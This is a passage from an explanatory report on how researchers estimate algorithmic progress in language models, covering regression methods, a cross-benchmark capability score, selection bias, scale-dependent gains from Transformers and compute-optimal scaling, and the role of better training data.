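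The discrepancy is small compared with the uncertainty in the rate. Over nine years, the 95% interval for the halving time corresponds to a total gain of between about 190× and 17 million×. Ho and colleagues also point out that the 22,000× total comes from compounding an annual rate, and that they never observe a gain that large, or even one of 10,000×, between models in their data.

The relative contributions of compute and methods depend less on the number of years. If physical compute doubles every 6 months and better methods halve the compute required every 8.4 months, physical compute accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, whether the period is nine years or ten.

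Shapley values attribute a larger share of progress to compute. Ho and colleagues used them to divide the fall in perplexity from one model to another between scale and better methods. Across the pairs they compared, more parameters and data accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement, and better methods for 5% to 40%. The share for methods was about 41% between a recurrent network of 2012 and an LSTM of 2016, but only 5% between an early Transformer of 2018 and GPT-2 a year later. The second share is lower mainly because OpenAI made GPT-2 so much bigger. A low share for methods can therefore result from unusually fast growth in compute, even if methods improved as quickly as before.

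### The exponential curve is an assumption

Both regressions produce a constant annual rate because their equations assume one. In u, the term 0.159 × (year − 2012) rises by the same amount every year. In the language-model equation, g_N and g_D are constants. If all the progress between 2012 and 2023 had come in two sudden jumps, the equations would still give a single halving time, and the fitted curve would still be a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

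Erdil and Besiroglu would have preferred to estimate each year's efficiency separately, but they had few networks from the early years. They chose a constant rate to keep the noise down, and they warn readers not to conclude that the pace "has actually been constant". Ho and colleagues say their equation isn't reliable for short periods or single innovations. They tried adding a Transformer term and a one-time break in the trend, but the test for a break was too weak to rule out modest changes of pace.

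The 91% figure measures how well the equation predicts a model's score from its size, data and date together. Size and data explain much of the variation, so the equation could fit well even if methods actually improved quite unevenly over time.

### One capability score from many benchmarks

Perplexity on Wikipedia text is a narrow measure of what recent models can do, and most benchmarks that test more useful skills last only a year or two before the best models approach full marks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, deals with this by putting models and benchmarks on one scale. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

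score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

where σ is the logistic function again. Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve.

The scale needs a fixed point, so the researchers gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, which corresponds to a predicted WinoGrande score of 83%, and GPT-5 has 2.65, which corresponds to 93%. These scores are close, but harder benchmarks separate the two models more clearly. Models tested on both easy and hard benchmarks link the two ends of the scale, so the method can compare an old model with a new one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about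 a fifth of all possible pairings of model and benchmark.

Epoch AI publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version of this score as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A single number can't capture all of a model's strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, score higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on one that involves recognising places in pictures. To check whether companies inflate their scores by training for popular tests, the researchers compared benchmarks whose results AI companies publish with benchmarks whose results they don't. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 higher on the published ones, which is less than three months of progress at the frontier's pace of 0.55 a year, and chance could explain the difference.

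Neither compute nor date enters the calculation of the capability score. The researchers bring them in afterwards, with the equation

C = k·log F + b

where C is now the capability score, F is training compute and log is the natural logarithm. The slope k says how much capability rises with compute when methods stay the same, and b stands for the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

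To estimate k, the researchers needed models that differed in compute but shared a training recipe. They found three such families, all from Meta (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to the capability score. They then calculated b for each model at the frontier of capability, excluding distilled models, and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. This gives a rate of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year. Across the three families and their confidence intervals, the estimates range from 1× to 50× a year.

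Changing the method moves the central estimate by nearly as much as changing the family:

- Following the models with the highest b at each date, instead of those with the highest capability, gives 9× a year, with estimates from 3× to 40×.
- Including distilled models, and with them Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, gives about 5×.
- Estimating k from all models at once gives 3.5× (95% interval 2.6× to 4.8×) for the models with the highest b, and 2.7× (1.1× to 6.5×) for the most capable ones.
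- An ordinary regression of capability on compute and date together gives 20× (7× to 40×).

The 3.5× estimate has the narrowest interval, but that is no reason to prefer it, because the estimate has a known bias. Newer models tend to combine more compute with better methods, so a line fitted to all the models overstates how much compute helps. This makes k higher, and less of the improvement is attributed to methods.

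### Separating compute from the date

Almost all of this spread comes from uncertainty about k. The rate is again a residual, so it depends heavily on how much of the improvement compute explains. If frontier capability rises by 0.55 a year and compute by a factor of G, then

annual gain = e^(0.55/k)/G.

The next table compares the formula's results with the published estimates for the most capable models. It uses G = 4.5, a value chosen for this report so that the average k reproduces the published 6×.

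| Models used to estimate k | k | Formula | Published estimate | Published range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 22× | 20× | 7× to 50× |
| Average of three families | 0.168 | 5.9× | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Llama | 0.18 | 4.7× | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 3.5× | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| All models together | 0.22 | 2.7× | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |

With the growth of capability and compute held fixed, raising k from 0.12 to 0.22 lowers the estimate from 22× to 2.7×. The researchers were more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure than of the other two, but had no strong reason to exclude it.

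Data on more models of the usual kind would not necessarily determine k, because compute rises with date. Suppose every developer used exactly 4.5 times more compute each year. Capability would then rise each year by k × ln 4.5 from compute and by Δb from methods. The data would show only the sum, so any k would fit perfectly with a suitable Δb. Ho and colleagues face the same problem with parameters, data and date. Epoch AI's summary for a wider audience lists it among the main limitations of their work.

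A regression can separate the effect of compute from that of better methods only because models trained in the same year use different amounts of compute. In any year, university groups train small models and large companies train big ones. Comparing these models shows how compute affects performance with the date held fixed. But this works only if the developers of big models have methods that are, on average, no better or worse than those of other developers that year.

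### When better methods go with larger or smaller runs

That condition is the target of Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. Taken literally, the equation that Ho and colleagues fitted makes the quality of methods depend on the date alone. In 2025, Anthropic, xAI and a university laboratory would all have had equally good algorithms. Whitfill replaces this with a version in which developers differ:

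D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t + ε)

Here ε measures how far a developer's methods are ahead of or behind the trend for that year. It averages zero and has no trend over time. To keep the algebra short, Whitfill assumes a very large model and no irreducible loss, which leaves only the data term. Taking logarithms gives

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year × t − βε.

The regression includes D and t but not ε, because nobody observes it. Economists call this an omitted-variable problem. If ε is unrelated to D within a year, omitting it only adds noise. Otherwise, the coefficients are wrong, and adding more models to the dataset doesn't correct them.

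Suppose the developers with the most data also have the best methods. Their models have a lower loss for both reasons, but the regression attributes the whole difference to data. It therefore overestimates β, which leaves less of the improvement over time for methods to explain and makes β_year too low. Both errors lower the estimated rate of progress, β_year/β. Whitfill proves that the estimated rate is too low when dataset size and hidden quality are positively correlated, and too high when they are negatively correlated. The proof requires mild conditions, such as that datasets grow over time and that more data helps.

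The correlation could plausibly be positive or negative. A company that can gather and clean a huge dataset probably also has skilled engineers in other areas. But a company with much better methods may not need to scale up as far. Whitfill imagines Anthropic beating xAI's best model with a modest amount of data, and then having no commercial reason to use more.

To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill ran a simulation using the actual dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues. He set the true growth of data efficiency at 45% a year and generated artificial losses with different correlations between ε and D. The regression estimated growth of 16.5% a year when the correlation was 0.5 and 93% when it was −0.5. These are continuous growth rates, so the true halving time was about 18 months, while the estimates imply roughly 50 months and 9 months. The 93% figure is close to Ho and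 colleagues' estimate for data efficiency, so a moderate negative correlation could have doubled their estimated rate. Whitfill cautions that the size of the bias depends on how much he let developers differ, which he had to guess.

He also offers rough evidence about the direction of the bias. A later re-analysis of Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments puts β at about 0.37. Those experiments hold the algorithm fixed, so they can't have this bias. Ho and colleagues estimated β at about 0.04. If the experimental value is right and β_year stays the same, their growth rate for data efficiency is about nine times too high, and data efficiency improves by a factor of about 1.1 a year rather than the 2.5 their coefficients imply.

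Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and part of the gap has a simpler cause. The experimental exponent describes the fall in reducible loss. Ho and colleagues set the irreducible loss to zero, so their exponent describes the fall in total loss, which is proportionally slower. In the earlier example of a model with 1 billion parameters, only 0.89 of the loss of 2.58 was reducible, so an exponent of 0.37 would be about 0.13 if measured against total loss. But β_year would shrink in the same proportion, so the rate would not change. This rough calculation leaves about a threefold gap to be explained by selection and other causes.

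Ho and colleagues had considered the irreducible loss as an explanation for their low exponents but gave it little weight, because including it in the fit barely changed the exponents. However, that fit put the irreducible loss close to zero, so it was a weak test. They preferred the explanation that about 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, a range in which scaling laws with quite different exponents look alike.

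The *Rosetta Stone* method avoids some of this problem. Models in one Llama family share a recipe, so differences in hidden quality can't distort k very much. However, k then depends on twelve models from one company. The paper's ordinary regression, which gave 20× a year, doesn't limit the distortion in this way.

Whitfill suggests two remedies. Researchers could run experiments in which they choose the compute and the algorithm themselves, or they could look for an event that changed how much compute some developers had without changing the quality of their methods. A sudden shortage of chips that hit some companies and spared others might work, provided it didn't also affect their research.

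### The range of estimates in 2026

Ho accepted the criticism in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026. He wrote that his paper's assumption of equal software quality across all laboratories at any one time was "clearly false", and he called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill had also found a bug in the paper's code, though fixing it made little difference. A recalculation with updated data left the central estimate at about 3× a year but widened the 95% interval from 1.8–6.3× to 1.5–64×.

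Ho's article brings together the main estimates for language models, with error bars that stretch from about 1.1× to 300× a year.

| Source | Central estimate | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, recalculated | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI, median of trend lines | 16× | 2× to 200× around a best guess of 20× |

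Some of the ranges are confidence intervals from a regression, one combines intervals from several model families, and MIRI's is Aaron Scher's personal judgement. The estimates also differ in what they cover, since Ho and colleagues measured only the main next-token stage of training, up to 2023, whereas the others include some gains from post-training. None of the estimates captures those gains properly, because developers publish so little about the compute they use for post-training.

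Ho's own best guess is about 10× a year, counting all training compute, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. This means a halving time of 3.6 months, with a range from 2 months to a year. He adds that his estimate might change from one day to the next. His main argument for a rate of at least several times a year is that different methods all give a rate that high, which he doubts is a coincidence. He also cites individual comparisons, such as the one between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b.

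The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence because they aren't independent. MIRI's trend lines and the *Rosetta Stone* regressions both use Epoch AI's compute estimates, and every method uses models that companies chose to build, at sizes they chose. Still, the true rate could be near 1× only if every method overestimated it by a lot, and the known biases don't all push the estimates in the same direction.

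Ho also finds his own figure hard to reconcile with how little the models have changed. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at 10× a year its methods should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two models have broadly similar designs.

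## Gains that depend on the size of the training run and on the baseline

Researchers can find out where such large gains came from by rebuilding old methods and measuring them. Gundlach and colleagues did this for the language models of 2012 to 2023, aiming to explain Ho and colleagues' total gain of 22,000×. Most of the individual improvements they tested were small. Two changes that become more valuable as training runs get bigger produced most of the gain they could account for.

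### Testing improvements one at a time

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system, or swaps it for an older version, to measure how much it contributes. Gundlach and colleagues started from a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced its components one by one. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss they could all reach. A component can look bad just because the learning rate doesn't suit it, so they tried several learning rates for each version.

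| Older component | Newer component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| GeLU (the function each unit applies to its input) | SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Sinusoidal position encoding | Rotary encoding | 1.44× |
| Earlier learning-rate schedules | Cosine schedule | under 1.05× |
| Rescaling signals after each layer | Rescaling them before each layer | 1.87× |
| LayerNorm (a way of rescaling signals) | RMSNorm | 1.09× |
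| SGD (a procedure for adjusting the weights) | AdamW | 1.67× |

Some of these gains depend on the other settings. SGD performed very badly with batches of more than 128 examples, and came within a factor of 1.67 of AdamW only with batches of 64 and settings recommended by a recent study. Other studies' estimates of the gain from rotary encoding range from 10% to 70%. Gundlach and colleagues noticed that papers introducing a method tend to report a larger gain than later papers that test it against alternatives.

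A mixture-of-experts network contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token, whereas a dense network uses all its parameters every time. Mixture-of-experts is hard to test in very small models, so they used published comparisons to estimate its gain at about 2×. They left out better ways of cutting text into tokens because the evidence was too uncertain.

Replacing an LSTM with the full modern Transformer cut the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3 by a factor of 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of less than 100× at this scale, even with generous allowances for the improvements they had not tested.

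### Training both architectures at many sizes

Gundlach and colleagues next checked whether larger models gained more. They trained LSTMs, modern Transformers and Transformers with four components reverted to earlier forms. They trained all the models, which had about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, on the same collection of web text, with 40 tokens per parameter. By the 6ND rule, the largest run took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they fitted a power law to each architecture's best results.

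| Architecture | Scaling exponent | Reducible loss removed by ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 19% |
| Older-style Transformer | 0.089 | 19% |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 14% |

The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the refinements that separate them give about the same gain in a large run as in a small one. But the small difference in their exponents, if real, would nearly double that gain as compute grows a millionfold. The LSTM falls behind much faster. In an earlier version of the paper, Gundlach and colleagues reported that the modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 6.3× at a loss of 5.3 to 26× at a loss of 4.4.

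Most earlier studies had found that changes of method barely affect the scaling exponent. In 2017, for example, Hestness and colleagues found no difference in the exponent between LSTMs and another kind of recurrent network, or between two optimisers. But in 2021 Droppo and Elibol found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs in speech models. This gives some independent support to Gundlach and colleagues' result, although on a different kind of data.

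### Why the gain grows with compute

Suppose that the reducible loss of each method follows its own power law:

old method: L − E = a_old × C^(−α_old)

new method: L − E = a_new × C^(−α_new)

A developer spends C on the new method. To reach the same loss with the old one, the developer would need a budget C_old for which

a_old × C_old^(−α_old) = a_new × C^(−α_new).

Solving for C_old and dividing by C gives the compute-equivalent gain:

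G(C) = (a_old/a_new)^(1/α_old) × C^(α_new/α_old − 1)

The first factor is a constant. If the exponents are equal, the second factor is C⁰, or 1, and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain rises with scale as long as both power laws hold.

With an exponent ratio of about 1.35, the gain grows as C^0.35, so ten times the compute makes the gain about 2.2 times larger. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the gain grows by a factor of 4.1^0.35, or about 1.6, a year. Gundlach and colleagues give a figure of 63% a year, which is equivalent to a halving time of about 17 months.

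The measured gain can grow without any new ideas. If developers had settled on one Transformer design and only trained larger copies of it, its measured gain over the LSTM would still have risen by 63% a year. After five years, the gain would have been more than eleven times larger.

The exact rate is less certain than the mechanism. The exponents in the table above have a ratio of 1.39, which implies growth of about 73% a year, and rounding explains only part of the difference. The rate also depends on the direction of the comparison. The saving from using a Transformer to match an LSTM with budget C grows as C^(1 − α_old/α_new), which is slower than G(C). With a ratio of 1.35 and the same growth in budgets, this saving grows by about 44% a year.

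The same problem affects estimates based on capability scores. The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that better methods add the same amount of capability at every compute budget. If some methods add more at larger budgets, the compute they save depends on the level of capability, and no single annual factor describes the savings. To measure this effect, researchers would need to compare capability gains at several fixed budgets, from small to large. The paper leaves the question for later work for lack of suitable models at different scales.

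### Splitting compute between parameters and data

The second change whose benefit grows with scale is in how developers divide a compute budget between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any increase on a larger model. Under their rule, parameters grow as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, where C is training compute. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase the two in about equal proportion. Researchers often call this Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained.

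Later work traced the earlier recommendation to the small models Kaplan and colleagues studied, the parameters they left out of their counts, and the way they raised the learning rate at the start of training.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the effect of the mistake without training any models. They assumed that the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues is correct, with the constants given earlier, and worked out the loss under each rule. With 10²² FLOP, the 2020 rule gives a model of about 41 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens, with a loss of 2.23. The best split is about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens, with a loss of 2.14. With the best split, a developer could have reached a loss of 2.23 using 3.4 times less compute.

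Their formula gives these gains at other budgets:

| Budget under the 2020 rule | Gain from the best split |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 2.6× |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.1× |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.0× |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.2× |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1.8× |
| 10²² FLOP | 3.4× |
| 10²³ FLOP | 7.3× |

The two rules nearly agree around 10¹⁹ FLOP but diverge for larger training runs, so this gain doesn't follow a power law. That divergence may also explain why the mistake lasted two years. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) suggests that the mistake made little difference until training runs became very large, and that finding it required many expensive runs.

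### The total at 2023 compute

To estimate the total gain, Gundlach and colleagues extended their fitted curves to the compute of a typical leading model in 2023. On the trend they used, that is about 10²² FLOP. In the current version of the paper, three factors make up the total:

| Change | Gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a Transformer scaled by the 2020 rule | 352× | 72% |
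| From the 2020 rule to the best split | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The gains multiply, so the shares come from their logarithms. The first two changes account for 88% of the total.

An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930×, and the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, still has that figure. In that version, the two changes together accounted for close to 90% of the gain, almost the same share as in the later version. MIT FutureTech, the group behind the paper, gives the share as 91% at 2025 compute levels, also based on the earlier version.

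The revised gain of 3,360× falls short of 22,000× by a factor of 6.5, while the original 6,930× fell short by a factor of about 3. Gundlach and colleagues thought better data, better tokenisation and many small improvements could cover the original shortfall. Over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, the revised gain averages about 2.1× a year, compared with the 2.7× that Ho and colleagues estimated.

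The total also depends on which runs count as leading. Epoch AI points out that the compute trend comes from its database of notable models, which puts the frontier close to 10²³ FLOP in 2024 and 2025. Some companies used far more compute, including Alibaba, which trained Qwen2.5-72B with roughly 80 times as much. If the gain over the LSTM grows as C^0.35, a run with a thousand times the trend's compute has eleven times the gain, even with the same algorithm.

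*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, uses the earlier version's figures to compare this growth with progress at a fixed budget. From 2017 to 2025, the gain was 21,400× at the compute frontier (a halving time of about 7 months) but only 155× at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP (about 13 months). The gain at the fixed budget comes almost entirely from replacing the LSTM, so someone who already had a Transformer in 2017 would have seen far less progress at that budget.

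### The choice of reference algorithm

Gundlach and colleagues show that if a company trains a modern mixture-of-experts Transformer each year, with the same design but more compute each time, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends entirely on the reference algorithm. The gain over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, while the gain over a dense Transformer stays at 2×, so its growth rate is zero.

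Using a Transformer scaled by the 2020 rule as the baseline gives a third answer. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the formula for the two splits implies that the gain rises by about 12% a year between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP, and by about 60% a year between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP. A chart of these gains would show progress speeding up, even though the company had changed only its budget.

These measurements are correct relative to their baselines. If the fitted curves hold, an LSTM would need that much more compute to match a Transformer. But a developer who already uses a Transformer can't get that gain again. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a researcher could be certain of exponential growth relative to an old algorithm and still have no guarantee of any improvement on current models.

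Effective compute has the same difficulty. With the LSTM as the baseline and an exponent ratio of 1.35, a tenfold increase in physical compute raises effective compute about 22-fold. A forecaster who attributes the extra factor of 2.2 to that year's new ideas will get the right total only while compute keeps growing at the same rate. If compute growth slows, this part of the measured progress slows too. This matters for any forecast in which AI systems take over research while the supply of compute stays fixed.

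Forethought disputes one part of the example, citing two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts over dense Transformers grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. If these studies are right, the company's models would show progress relative to a dense Transformer too, and the share of gains that depend on scale would be even larger than Gundlach and colleagues calculated. The two estimates of the effect's size conflict, since the larger gain comes from the smaller compute budget. Gundlach and colleagues accept that the gains from newer ways of scaling mixture-of-experts models may depend on scale, but say that these methods fall outside the period they studied.

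### Whether separate gains multiply

Researchers usually assume that a method with a 2× gain and another with a 3× gain give a 6× gain together. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by comparing the product of the effects from their single ablations with the effect of changing everything at once.

| Comparison at a loss of 5.3 | Product of separate gains | Gain measured jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Older-style to modern Transformer | 3.55× | 1.33× |
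| LSTM to modern Transformer | 21.7× | 7.9× |

In both cases the product is nearly three times too high, probably because developers choose components that work well together. An old component may do worse in a modern network than in the one it was designed for, which would inflate the new component's measured benefit in an ablation. For example, AdamW's predecessor, Adam, helps Transformers considerably, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimisers.

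The size of the effect is uncertain, however. The joint figures come from the fitted scaling curves. When Gundlach and colleagues used individual training runs instead, the modern Transformer's gain over the older-style one was 2.7×, much closer to the product of 3.55×. For the LSTM, individual runs gave 5.9×, which widens the gap. Multiplying the gains claimed in separate papers probably overestimates total progress, but these experiments can't show by how much.

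Vladimir Nesov has raised a different objection in online discussion, about multiplying gains from different periods. A method adds to the capabilities of future models only if it still works at their scale and helps with the tasks people then care about. Suppose one year's best idea makes small translation models four times more efficient, the next year's does the same for models that write code, and the third year's for models that solve mathematical problems. Multiplying the three gains gives 64×, even though no model has become 64 times more efficient at any task.

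Filtering the training data may be a real example of a gain that shrinks with scale. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering helps when compute is limited but loses its value as compute grows, until it becomes better to keep all the data. A gain measured on small models would then be missing from the largest ones. Some of the most important gains clearly do last at larger scales, including the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM and the advantage of a better split between parameters and data. The objection is therefore strongest against totals that add up many small improvements over a decade, and weaker against a comparison of two complete methods on the same task.

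### Extrapolation, tuning and coverage

The 352× figure is for an LSTM that nobody has trained. Gundlach and colleagues measured LSTMs in runs of roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP and extrapolated the trend to a budget about 100,000 times larger, so a small error in the slope produces a large error in the estimate.

They tested this by making the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents 25% smaller or larger. The total ranged from 485× to 35,860× when they kept the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value, and from 17× to 2.16 million× when they instead held the coefficient of the power law fixed. The second range is less informative because changing the exponent this way also changes the predicted losses at the scales they had measured. The first range still includes totals far below Ho and colleagues' 22,000× and well above it. The two changes that depend on scale account for most of the total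 throughout.

The reported confidence intervals are narrow, at no more than ±0.001 for each exponent, but they reflect only how closely the results fit the lines. They don't account for the possibility that the curve bends at larger scales or that better settings would have improved the LSTM.

Tuning is probably the more serious concern. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. They based their LSTM on a strong recipe from 2017 but turned off dropout, a technique that prevents a network from memorising a small dataset. This change lowered one model's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. They also tried two-layer LSTMs, which did worse at every size. Still, better settings could exist, especially for larger models. SGD seemed hopeless for training Transformers until researchers found suitable settings. If better tuning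 made the LSTM's curve steeper, the gain at 2023 compute would shrink.

The short training passages may have the opposite effect. Each was 128 tokens long, so the experiments could not show much benefit from methods that help with long documents. Gundlach and colleagues make this point about rotary encoding, whose benefit they expect to depend on length.

The experiments did not cover training data. Published comparisons suggest that most of the common web datasets are within a factor of 3 of each other in efficiency, although the developers of one newer dataset claim a gain of 10×. Datasets can also affect scaling exponents, so better data might produce another gain that grows with compute.

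The study also stops in the first half of 2023. A commenter on Byrnes's post listed many techniques from recent Chinese models that it doesn't cover, including Muon, a newer optimiser that the commenter credited with a gain of about 2×. One of the paper's authors replied that they knew of these techniques and considered them important, but had set out to explain Ho and colleagues' estimate, which covers the same period. So the small contribution from "everything else" is not evidence that developers have found little since then.

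Retraining old models partly tests the claim that algorithmic progress has been slow at small scales. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues write in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5× a year at a fixed level of performance, so it can't come from training ever larger models. The 700-fold gain is hard to reconcile with the few-fold gains that Gundlach and colleagues found among Transformers.

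But training time also depends on chips and on how well software uses them. Byrnes considers a similar case, nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of benchmarks at about 1/600 of the cost. He suggests that cheaper hardware might account for 6×, better learning algorithms for 5×, software optimisation for 2.5× and better data for 8×. These are rough guesses, chosen to fit the total. They show that algorithms could account for only a small part of a large fall in cost, but they don't establish that this happened.

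### What Byrnes and Ho make of the result

Byrnes thinks the 8-month halving time is mostly an artefact of how Ho and colleagues measured it. In his hypothetical example, developers switch to Transformers in 2018 and then only scale them up, and the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold by 2025. A comparison with the LSTM would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, even though they had not changed.

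Byrnes considers the Transformer a major advance and says developers later corrected one important mistake in how they scaled it. He estimates that all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than 10×, or about 30% a year. This includes 2× to 3× for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5× for the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and perhaps another 2× for those they left out. He considers data, longer context and new kinds of training important but counts them separately. Byrnes says that he has no experience of training language models and wrote the post quickly, so his figures are best read as one outsider's summary of the evidence.

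Another commenter on his post doubted that this mistake affects Ho and colleagues' regression, because their data include many Transformers trained after 2018 with different amounts of compute. If later models were no better than earlier ones of the same size, the regression should show no progress among them. This defence is reasonable in principle, but the preferred equation gives LSTMs and Transformers the same scaling exponents, so it cannot directly represent a steeper curve. Compute also rises so closely with date that some of the effect could end up in the time terms. Nobody has yet shown how much of the 8-month figure comes from this.

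Ho largely accepts the argument. Writing for Epoch AI, he says that most statistical estimates, including his own, assume that gains don't depend on scale, and that trend lines through record-holders have too few reliable points to detect such a dependence. He now thinks that much of the measured progress may come from scaling up a few innovations rather than from a constant supply of new ones.

Ho also doesn't want to rely too heavily on one paper, and he calls the extrapolation over five orders of magnitude "heroic", since the dependence on scale might change at larger scales. Hans Gundlach told him that the experiments were so small because the project had little compute. Ho would like someone to repeat them with larger models and to include better data and post-training.

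The earlier version of the paper implies a rate of 2.23× a year, which also doesn't match Ho's own best guess of about 10×. He cautions that the two figures measure somewhat different things, and that newer innovations or larger budgets could raise the lower one. But he notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Gains that appear only when developers train larger models can't explain that improvement, and Ho thinks better data is the more likely cause.

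## What the number contains besides algorithms

Developers can reduce the compute a model needs by training it on better text, without changing its algorithm. Most forecasts split progress into compute and "algorithmic progress", and the second term includes everything the first doesn't explain, such as these gains from better data. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, objected to the label in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He thinks data accounts for a large part of what forecasters have credited to algorithms, and that they should treat it as a third input.

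### Better data

Millidge's main example is a comparison of Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025. He describes their architectures and training set-ups as practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on loosely filtered web pages. Alibaba added huge amounts of machine-written mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions to Qwen3's training data, and these are much closer to what benchmarks test. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would still do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody measures that. So a gain "at fixed performance" may apply only to the kinds of task that appear in tests.

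Millidge also points to how much developers spend on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and as far as he can tell, most of it came from big AI developers. They pay doctors and scientists to write questions with worked answers, and developers now also train models in copies of popular websites. This spending shows that developers value data highly, but it doesn't measure how much compute the data saves. Millidge admits that his case rests on experience in the field and is "theoretically just vibes".

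The argument applies more naturally to benchmark scores than to loss. Byrnes says in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that better training data should have little effect on the regression by Ho and colleagues, because they measured perplexity on fixed collections of text. This may understate the effect, since better data cut perplexity by about a third in the experiment with added Wikipedia text mentioned earlier. Training data that resembles the test can help a lot with either benchmark scores or loss.

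Comparisons between released models rarely separate the effect of better methods from the effect of data. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matches two model families from 2023 on a common-sense test while using roughly a tenth of their compute. The commenter took this as evidence of better methods. Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books, so data could explain the result just as well.

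Millidge proposed training old and new recipes on old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from. In September 2026, researchers reported a small-scale test of this kind. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one openly published model recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest collection is OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The latest is UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection whose developers used a trained classifier to select useful text.

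The researchers trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and looked for the best model size at each compute budget. They used the same tokeniser and context length throughout. Loss is hard to compare between models trained on different text, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple choice.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain over six years | Gain per year |
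|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Better model recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Product of the two | 44× | 1.88× |
| Both changes, measured together | about 15× | 1.57× |

At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, changing the data alone gained 3.2 times as much as changing the recipe alone. But the last two rows differ by a factor of three, and changing both together gained only about a quarter more than changing the data alone.

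The experiment also found that recipe and data affect the score almost independently. Giving each recipe and each data collection a fixed number of points explained 88% of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations. This seems to contradict the previous result, but adding points on a test is the same as multiplying compute gains only if all the scaling curves are parallel straight lines on the logarithmic axis.

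Suppose that at a given budget better data adds 6 points, a better recipe adds 3, and both together add 9. If every curve rises by 6 points for each tenfold increase in compute, the compute gains are 10×, 3.2× and 32×, so the two separate gains multiply to give the combined one. Now suppose that the curve for the full combination is steeper, at 8 points for each tenfold increase. Cutting its compute 13-fold then brings the score back to the old level, so the combined gain is only 13× instead of 32×, even though the points still add up.

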